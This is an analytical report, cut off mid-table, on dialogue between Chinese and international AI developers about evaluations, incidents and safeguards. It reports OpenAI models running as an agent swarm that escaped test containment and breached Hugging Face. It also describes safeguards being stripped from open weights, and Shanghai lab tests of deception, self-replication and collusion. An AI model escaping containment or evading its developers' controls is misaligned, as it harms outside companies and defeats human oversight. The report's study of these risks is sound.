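# Dialogue between Chinese and international frontier AI developers on evaluations, incidents and safeguards

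## The developers, the three subjects and the kinds of channel

A frontier AI developer is a company or laboratory whose models are at or near the highest capability of the day, and an international developer is one based outside China. Dialogue between Chinese and international frontier developers means regular contact about tests of whether a model can do dangerous things, incidents in which a model does harm, and the safeguards meant to prevent such harm. Little of this contact happens in public view. Most known talks on AI safety between China and other countries are between governments, or between companies and outside experts. An agreement between two ministries or a seminar among professors does not put one developer's engineers in touch with another's.

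### The developers and the gap between them

Technology giants and a handful of startups build China's AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The giants are Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Tencent, and ByteDance (the company behind TikTok). The startups include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), MiniMax in Shanghai, and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai and makes the GLM models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in Beijing in 2019, and that in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public.

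The main international developers are Mistral, in France, and five American-owned companies: OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate that the top US laboratories can use roughly sixteen times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad.

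Analysts usually express the gap between the two groups as a lag, which is the number of months between the release of an American model and the release of a Chinese model that equals it on tests. CAISI uses a method from the scoring of school examinations. It treats each model as a pupil with an unknown ability θ and each task as a question with an unknown difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half when ability and difficulty match and rises towards one as ability exceeds difficulty. Fitting this formula to all the results gives each model a single ability score. In May 2026 CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's model was about level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

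Other testers use different tasks and comparisons. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index and compares closed models with open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this comes close to a comparison between the countries. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate for cyber capability, meaning skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its own estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

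| Published in 2026 | Estimate by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general capability | about 8 months |
| May | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general capability | 4 months on average |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general capability | about 6 months, from release dates |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | about 4 months, from release dates |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
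| October | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| December | 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese models, general capability | about 6.5 months |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro trailed by only about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek picked and reported itself. CAISI included tasks that it keeps unpublished so that developers cannot train on the answers. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that people who run private tests often use third-party hosts for Chinese models, and a poor host can make a model look worse than it is.

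Some news articles describe Chinese and US models as nearly equal. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, and El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in Spanish, says Moonshot's Kimi K3 practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model in July. Two models can have similar scores even when one is many months behind, because strong models all do well on easy tests. On a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI recorded 90% for V4 Pro and 96% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites programs in another language, the scores were 44% and 78%.

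Release dates probably understate the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's average lag of about seven. The gap may also be growing. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* put the possible lag at up to nine months, as Chinese companies lost access to rented American chips and US developers tightened their defences against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

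A fair central estimate is that Chinese models trail American ones by half a year in both general and cyber capability, give or take several months. If it holds, a dangerous skill that an American developer finds in its model today is likely to appear in a Chinese model within a year. AISI cautions against applying its estimate to the newest skills, since it does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in cyber capability that two closed American models made in April 2026.

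### Open and closed models

A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, or keep them on its own servers and sell access over the internet. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu publish the weights of their main models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI mostly sell access. There are exceptions among both Chinese and international developers. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as closed, and according to Tom's Hardware, Alibaba has also kept its newer Qwen 4 closed. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 as open.

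The reasons appear to be largely commercial. Free weights have made Chinese models popular around the world, 80,000 Hours notes, but they bring in little money, with China's six leading AI companies together earning about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. For a company that trails the leaders and is short of chips, wide use may be worth more than subscriptions it would struggle to sell or serve. Customers who run the weights on their own machines also send no data to the developer. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase run Chinese models on local servers, El Financiero reports, and the San Francisco startup Polsia cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a MiniMax model. A company with the strongest model has more to lose by giving it away, and keeping the weights also lets it watch for misuse, block users or withdraw the model.

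This difference largely determines who can examine whose model. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and ran them on its own servers, which requires no permission from Zhipu. It used the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, and for the capability tests it had versions with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. A tester in Beijing without that access could study only the version sold to the public, with its filters on, and could not examine the model's internal workings.

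American testers still lack a good deal of information. CAISI did not test Zhipu's own online service and warns that results there could differ, especially on safeguards. A model's weights do not contain the company's internal test results or records of misuse, and Zhipu published no results of its own on cyber capability or safeguards. Outsiders also have to wait for a company to publish the weights. Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3's weights when British and American testers examined the model in July 2026, and because of the way the company hosted it, they could run only some of their cyber tests.

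### Evaluations, safeguards and incidents

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help make a pathogen or run a cyberattack. One example is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in which a model has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone gives it a way in. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test doesn't show how the model would perform against a well-defended system.

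Such results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that testers use to get a model's best performance. AISI did no special elicitation on the open-weight models it compared, and thinks its scores for them are probably a little low.

A safeguard is a measure that keeps a capability from causing harm. Developers train some safeguards into the model, chiefly refusal of harmful requests. Outside the model, they filter inputs and outputs, monitor use, check identities and protect the weights against theft. Trained refusal can be inconsistent. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI gave it. It refused none of the ten tasks that stated no malicious purpose but asked it to build working attacks on a web browser's code. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the refusals, and the developer cannot apply filters or monitoring to a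 copy on someone else's machine.

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or escapes its limits, and a near miss is an event that could have done so but did not. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* calls it the first reported case of frontier models breaching an outside company's defences during a laboratory's own evaluation. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the models ran as a swarm of about 700 agents, which are copies that act on their own.

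That event involved all three subjects. OpenAI was running an evaluation, the safeguard that should have contained the agents failed, and an incident at another company followed. If the containment had held at the last moment, the event would have been a near miss. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Because the model's weights were public, Hugging Face could do this without any contact with Zhipu. The information another developer would need to avoid the same failure is harder to get. At first, only OpenAI knew how it had sealed off the test and what its logs had recorded before the break-in.

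### Who can talk to whom

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, such as the US–China dialogue on AI that the US Treasury Secretary announced in September 2026. Only officials can commit a state, whether by signing an agreement, changing an export rule or promising to answer an emergency line. But they do not build the models, and Lim and Kok say the official talks lack private-sector involvement. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), former US official R. David Edelman points out that "intergovernmental" generally means that companies are not invited, even though AI, unlike nuclear weapons, came out of the private sector.

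Track 2 talks involve only non-officials, such as scholars and retired officials. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. Edelman says Track 2 is useful because participants can explore ideas at length, which serving officials have no time to do, while governments keep "total deniability" about the outcome. Track 1.5 talks also include serving officials, who attend in a private capacity so that their government can hear an idea early without having endorsed it. Company staff may attend either kind, but their presence does not make a meeting of experts an exchange between companies.

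Company-to-company exchange is direct contact between developers. Developers hold the test results and logs, know from experience why a safeguard failed, and can change their own practice without waiting for a treaty. But they cannot bind a government, and the law limits what they may share. Under the US deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if the release happens in the United States. Some proposals therefore rely on an intermediary that both sides trust to convene meetings, run tests or pass on reports.

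People who want developers to talk directly argue that the risks cross borders, while a few companies hold the knowledge needed to manage them. One developer could warn another before it trains a model with the same flaw, and they could compare much of their work, such as how they organise a risk assessment before release, without revealing trade secrets. Opponents fear leakage. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, describe two ways this can happen in expert talks. Participants may spread know-how that makes a rival's models more capable, or reveal how capable their own models already are. Some safety techniques also improve capability, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it more useful. Distrust between the companies' home countries increases these fears. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek,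 Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, and China called the accusation groundless.

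## Contacts from 2023 to late 2026

### The Geneva meetings of 2023

In July and October 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses, met Chinese AI experts in Geneva. Neither side announced the meetings, which became public when the Financial Times reported them in January 2024. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, which summarises that report, describes the company delegates as scientists and policy experts. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and the search company Baidu did not take part, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. Google DeepMind did not attend either, although DailyAI reports that it received a briefing.

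The Italian headline is misleading because the Chinese side sent no companies. A professor from Tsinghua could explain how people in Beijing thought about AI risk, and perhaps carry the American view back to officials, but probably could not say how ByteDance tested its models or what had gone wrong in its laboratories. The companies' absence may have mattered a little less than it seems, since Chinese universities and AI companies have close ties (Tsinghua researchers founded Zhipu, for instance). None of the accounts explains why the Chinese companies were missing.

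The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly on the Middle East and North Africa, hosted the meetings. The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024) quotes its founder, Salman Shaikh, as telling the Financial Times that he saw a chance to bring together "key US and Chinese actors working on AI". The organisers told White House, British and Chinese officials about the meetings beforehand, and evidently none of these governments stopped them. The Chinese embassy in London later gave the Financial Times a friendly but general comment about supporting discussion of AI governance.

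Participants in the talks discussed the risks of fast-improving AI and how to get more money into safety research. They went into more detail on policy proposals from two other events that year, the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI in July and the British government's AI Safety Summit in November. Attendees said their ultimate goal was to find a scientific way to develop more sophisticated AI safely. One argued that setting international safety standards required an agreement between these groups, and that others would be much easier to bring in afterwards.

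The published accounts mention no joint text, shared test or third meeting. The two rounds of talks may still have helped people on each side learn whom to call and which arguments the other side took seriously, but outsiders cannot easily check this. The Geneva talks do show that American developers were willing to send technical staff to a discreet meeting with Chinese experts, and that their government let them.

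### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

The UK invited China to its summit at Bletchley Park despite some domestic controversy, and China sent a vice minister. That same month, Chinese scientists who work with Western academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, issued a statement warning that advanced AI could pose an "existential risk" to humanity in the coming decades. They called for an international regulator, mandatory registration of advanced systems and 30% of research budgets to be spent on safety, Asia Business Daily reports. These demands went well beyond anything known from Geneva, but the scientists could not commit a company's research budget.

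At the next summit in the series, in Seoul in May 2024, developers from several countries signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the following summit explaining how it would assess severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

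OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all signed. Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company that signed, according to a commentary by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington. Zhipu then had the third-largest market share among Chinese companies selling language models to businesses, but Carnegie still regards the absence of the others as a substantial limitation. A shared minimum standard for safety practice does not work well if most of the companies in one of the two leading countries have not agreed to it.

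OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published frameworks of the kind the commitments describe. Zhipu's public record is thinner in at least one respect, since the company published no cyber or safeguard results for GLM-5.2. This does not prove that Zhipu broke its commitments, because a framework and a set of test results are different documents, but it leaves outsiders little evidence for judging whether the company kept them.

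The commitments also created no contact between the signatories. Zhipu and Anthropic each made a public promise, but neither was obliged to talk to the other or share test results. In principle, two published frameworks would give engineers on both sides something concrete to compare, which is more than most of the other contacts offer.

China sent a more senior representative, a vice premier, to the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In its newsletter AI Safety in China, the Beijing organisation Concordia AI describes this as a significant step up from Bletchley. It also judges that Paris, unlike the two earlier summits, produced no concrete safety protocols. At a side event, Chinese universities, research institutes, think tanks and AI laboratories announced the China AI Safety & Development Association.

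A Carnegie Endowment study (2025) traces the association to a small group of Chinese scientists who became worried about AI in the late 2010s. In Carnegie's account, their domestic standing improved when leading members of China's AI community attended the Bletchley summit and signed a global statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Safety became a legitimate policy priority, though still secondary to economic growth. If this account is right, taking part in a foreign summit and an international statement changed the debate inside China within a year or two. Foreign developers now have a Chinese body to approach that includes some laboratories, but there is no public sign so far that they have used it for regular technical talks.

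### Scholars, visitors and Concordia AI

Between summits, experts have kept up most of the contact. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, with Yao among the leading figures on the Chinese side. These are Track 2 meetings, like the Brookings–Tsinghua series, and both have continuity, which the Geneva talks of 2023 seem to have lacked. People who meet repeatedly can return to earlier disagreements. They can also work out which topics are safe to discuss, and a developer that wanted to talk to a foreign rival could use their conclusions. But these groups can only advise, and companies can ignore their advice.

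In the spring of 2026, a group of American and British AI experts and writers spent nine days visiting Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Alibaba Cloud. One of the travellers recalls in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that technicians at some labs were eager to exchange technical knowledge, especially with Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand, who write the newsletter Interconnects AI.

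The hosts had other motives as well. The Beijing News quoted an unnamed person the group met on the trip as saying that Chinese practical experience was ahead of the visitors', "apart from top American AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic". The same person saw the visit as a good chance to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas and hoped it might attract customers such as Apple and Walmart. The Lingua Sinica writer readily accepts this and warns that everyone the group met was trying to make a good impression.

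The remark may also be a complaint that the visitors came from the wrong places. A Chinese engineer who wants to learn how to run a hard evaluation would learn more from an engineer at Anthropic than from a well-informed writer, and presumably the Anthropic engineer would learn more from a Chinese engineer too. The trip suggests that at least some technical staff in China would welcome such a conversation. But their managers, lawyers and government might not allow it, and staff who are keen to talk about technical work in general may not be willing to discuss failures.

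In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. Politico reported the visit on 18 November, and *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises its story. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington, attended an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley and appeared at events around the UN General Assembly.

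Brian Tse, Concordia's chief executive, and Kwan Yee Ng, who leads its international work, said the conversations covered Chinese AI research, safety concerns and the possibility of a coordinated international slowdown. According to Ng, American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks.

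Both are questions about intentions. A visitor from a Chinese safety organisation can give an informed answer to the second but can only guess at the first. If some of the researchers who asked worked for American developers, their companies may have had no established way to ask a Chinese developer. Or the researchers may talk to Chinese counterparts and have wanted another opinion.

According to Politico, Google DeepMind has also taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted, while Anthropic did not reply to Politico's request for comment. Concordia had earlier briefed Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of mainly American developers, on its survey of AI safety work in China. The brief public description of the hosted discussions does not identify the other participants. The discussions would be the closest thing to a company-to-company exchange reported so far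 if Chinese developers took part, but would resemble the Geneva talks if the other participants were all academics.

The most recent public gathering shows how indirect the conversation can be. On 2 December 2026, Chinese AI figures met in Hong Kong at a governance forum organised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore, according to 谢 (2026), *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had recently published essays about the speed of AI progress and said that their companies had slowed some internal work. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the Chinese government, told the forum that "Development is paramount". The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which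 relays a South China Morning Post report, adds that Gong Ke, another senior strategist, wanted evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, to set the pace.

The panellists were not hostile to cooperation. Gong favoured compulsory incident reporting and wanted China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident. But the two American executives had made their argument in essays, and the Chinese scientists answered it some time later at a panel in Hong Kong, so nobody could ask Altman what his company had slowed down or ask a Chinese developer whether it had ever done the same.

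### The official dialogue

Governments have held separate talks. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk. Later that year Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva dialogue with that agreement. The result was real but narrow. The two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years, which is probably the best reason to call Geneva a disappointment. A first meeting on such a large subject was bound to be exploratory and needed a second to build on it.

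Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 ended the freeze, at least formally. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the two presidents had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, wanted to use the dialogue to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as hackers. Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from the public for fear of what hackers might do with it.

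The Chinese announcement left the agenda open, and Chinese scholars soon suggested topics. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thought a sweeping framework was unrealistic and preferred narrow subjects, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation and ways to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai considered incident reports, evaluation methods and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) suitable for exchange, provided it was reciprocal. She said China would not accept "being folded passively" into assessment frameworks that the United States had defined alone. The scholars do not speak for their government, but their topics match the subjects that developers know most about.

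Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they began about four months later, when he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, and that the United States proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchange as part of wider consultations on trade and the economy.

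The AI talks benefit from the fact that Bessent and He already knew each other and had a working channel with staff. But the two men are also in charge of tariffs, so a quarrel over trade can easily spill over into the AI talks. Neither runs a laboratory or a testing institute. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an incident channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, and that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise officials could pass on only what a company had chosen to disclose.

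A few days after the New York meeting, Xi visited Washington, where he and Trump agreed to set up the channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said that both leaders had agreed on it. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry respected the American wording but did not say that China would adopt it. The agreement's omissions matter much more than the disagreement over the name. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an investor interviewed by AFP asked whether the text defined an incident and who would be at each end of the line.

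That same week, on 23 September, the heads of two American developers, Amodei and Altman, addressed the UN Security Council, where China has a permanent seat. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by systems for verifying each other's commitments and then a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Developers thus spoke to Chinese officials about incidents, one of this report's three subjects, though in prepared speeches and with no Chinese developer there to reply.

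Bessent came closest to the subject of evaluations on 10 November, when he told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also hoped to discuss how to keep human judgment in command, and mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). In China, Phoenix TV reported the same plan to exchange testing standards in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Officials could exchange testing methods without sharing results that showed how dangerous any particular model was.

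Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision an AI system makes, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. This would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear understanding, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. The Chinese account promised, in general terms, greater cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

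Trump sounded more ambitious back in Washington the next day, when he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. The phrase was surprising because he had been firmly against new rules. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. In Shenzhen, a reporter had asked him what minimal safeguards would mean, and he answered that he and Xi did not discuss definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

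It remains unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November and said the two teams were working out the agenda and list of participants, partly in person and partly online. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's commentary in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still treated the session as a November event. Abiri wanted the two countries to discuss next what a developer must do before releasing a system. But in December the South China Morning Post described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Bessent and He also did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, so the exchange of testing practices probably did not happen there.

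There is also no public sign that either government invited a developer to the dialogue. Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, attended the Beijing and Washington summits, but Nvidia mainly sells hardware to AI developers, and attending a presidential summit is different from joining a working session on incidents.

China has also held government talks with other countries, including a first AI dialogue with the UK that AI Safety in China describes as covering development and governance. The UK has a government institute that has tested frontier models, so these talks could eventually cover evaluations in more depth than China's talks with the US have, though they would still be between officials.

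### Which contacts meet a strict definition

Strictly defined, dialogue between developers means that frontier developers from China and from elsewhere meet more than once to discuss a technical matter, such as a test, an incident or a safeguard. The table applies this definition to the main contacts. It leaves out summit speeches and the Hong Kong forum because they are public events, not working talks.

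| Contact | Chinese developer | International developer | Technical subject | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva meetings, 2023 | None reported | OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere | Partly; also policy | Two meetings |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Zhipu | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and others | Yes | No; a signing |
| Brookings–Tsinghua series | Not a party | Not a party | Partly | Yes |
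| Experts' tour of Chinese companies, 2026 | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and others | None reported | Partly | One trip |
| Concordia AI at OpenAI, 2026 | None reported | OpenAI | Partly | One visit |
| Discussions hosted by Concordia AI | Not known | Google DeepMind | Not known | Not known |
| US–China official dialogue, 2026 | None reported | None reported | Planned | One round confirmed |

None of these contacts is known to meet all three conditions. The Geneva meetings did not, mainly because no Chinese developer attended. The Seoul meeting involved companies from both sides and a suitable subject, but no conversation between the companies. The only unclear case is the discussions that Concordia hosted. A list of participants and a few dates would be enough to show whether they qualify.

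Some contact may well exist that nobody has reported. The second Geneva meeting went unreported for about three months, and companies have good reasons to keep such talks quiet while the US government accuses Chinese firms of copying American models. But a regular exchange between several developers would involve lawyers, managers and probably officials on both sides, so it would be hard to hide for years. Most likely, individual researchers know each other and sometimes talk, but their companies have no standing arrangement.

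American developers have only recently begun discussing safety coordination with one another. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been in talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Even between American companies, a technical exchange can fail before it begins. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close to an agreement earlier that year to stress-test each other's public models, but did not conclude it.

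## Exchanging dangerous-capability evaluations

Developers can exchange work on dangerous-capability evaluations in at least six ways, listed here roughly from least to most revealing. They can publish results, share their threat models and methods, share test questions, run the same test on their own models and compare scores, test each other's released models, or test each other's unreleased ones. Chinese and American institutions have published results, and outsiders regularly test Chinese models after release. There is no public sign that a Chinese developer has gone further with a foreign one. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's released models, and their exchange is the best available guide to how this works between competitors.

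### What each exchange reveals

Published results give away the least. If a company announces that its model solved 45% of a set of hacking tasks, a rival learns roughly how far the company has come, and perhaps that current methods can reach that level, but not how to reach it. But a score alone is not much use for safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the American non-profit's grading of AI companies, describes how Anthropic tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could help people with little expertise through the main steps of creating a biological threat. Anthropic used virology tasks developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio, and ran the final rounds on the version it released. With that much detail, a foreign developer could judge whether its own biology test measures the same thing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety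 Index Summer 2026* (2026), the five American-owned developers have since published fuller frameworks, though these sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

A threat model describes who might use an AI model to cause harm, what steps they would take and where the model would help them most. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by Concordia AI and Zhipu, uses four headings: the environment in which people deploy the model, the source of the threat, the capability that enables it, and society's ability to withstand it. Two developers could compare their answers under these headings at little risk, and might discover that one worries about lone amateurs and the other about organised criminals. More detailed exchanges carry more risk. A biological threat model that lists the steps at which amateurs usually fail would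 also show what an AI model must learn to help them. Test methods can transfer capability more directly. Testers often build software that lets a model run programs, read the results and try again, and software that makes one model a better hacker will probably do the same for another.

A company that shares its test questions shows its rival what it counts as dangerous. The rival could also train a model on the questions, which would raise the model's score without giving it the wider skill and would spoil the test for both companies. Answers are even more sensitive, because the answer to a hacking task may be a working attack, and the answer to a biology question may be the knowledge that the developer wants to keep from misuse. Export rules may therefore cover some of this material. To reduce these risks, a neutral body could hold the questions, or the companies could share old ones. According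 to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models were at apprentice level on cyber tasks in 2023, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that usually require an expert with ten years' experience. Questions that were hard two years ago may therefore be nearly useless for measuring danger, but two companies could still use them to check that they run and score a test in the same way.

Two developers could also agree on a test, run it on their own models and exchange only the scores. They wouldn't have to hand over any models, and they could include unreleased ones. Each could compare the other's scores with its own on a test it knows well. But each would have to trust the scores the other reports, and a company that wanted to appear safe could run the test carelessly and report a low score.

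A company that tests a rival's released model gets its own evidence about the model, learns where the safeguards fail, and collects thousands of outputs that it could use for distillation. The model's owner may also learn from the test questions, which usually pass through its servers because testers work through an application programming interface (API), the connection that customers' software uses to send requests to a model. One developer said in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) that it neither logs nor keeps what outside testers send and receive, to protect their intellectual property. A tester who downloads an open-weight model avoids sending questions through the owner's servers.

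Tests of unreleased models would improve safety the most, because the developer can still repair the model or delay it. They also reveal the most about the developer's plans. A rival would learn months in advance what the developer intends to sell, and might release its own model sooner in response. Companies from countries that distrust each other would probably want a controlled setting for such tests, like the British centre that examined Huawei's products.

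### Published tests in China

The most detailed Chinese evaluations come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of 18 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. The tests covered seven areas of risk: cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication (a model copying itself to other machines), and collusion between AI agents.

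The laboratory drew "red lines" at unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" at early signs that a model is approaching one. A model in the green zone needs only routine monitoring. In the yellow zone it needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and in the red zone the developer should suspend development or deployment. No model reached the red zone, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the green zone for self-replication and deception, although several reasoning models were in the yellow zone. For persuasion, most were in the yellow zone. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

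Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in issue 422 of his newsletter Import AI that the findings "rhyme with those that come out of Western labs". This is encouraging, since people with the same concerns have something to discuss. But it is weaker as independent confirmation, because the Shanghai researchers cite the risk work of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and their tools included Inspect, free testing software from AISI. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* likewise describes the evaluations as building on global best practices. Some of the agreement in results probably comes from shared methods, which the laboratory could take from public sources without talking to any foreign developer.

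By the end of January 2026 the laboratory had tested 13 newer models in five of the seven areas. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training data with as little as 1 to 5% flawed examples can make a model dishonest in unrelated areas. Any developer can use that result straight away, and it would not help anyone build a weapon.

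For cyberattacks, Liu and colleagues set up 32 tasks. In 17 of them, the model had to break into a single machine with one known weakness. The others involved networks of several machines, chains of attacks, or targets behind a firewall. Every model used the same agent software and passed a task if it succeeded once in up to five attempts. Liu and colleagues published part of the agent's instructions but left out the section on attack methods. The table gives the results for nine of the ten models tested, with the published rates for single machines converted into whole numbers.

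| Model | Developer | Single machines breached, of 17 | Overall score, from 0 to 1 |
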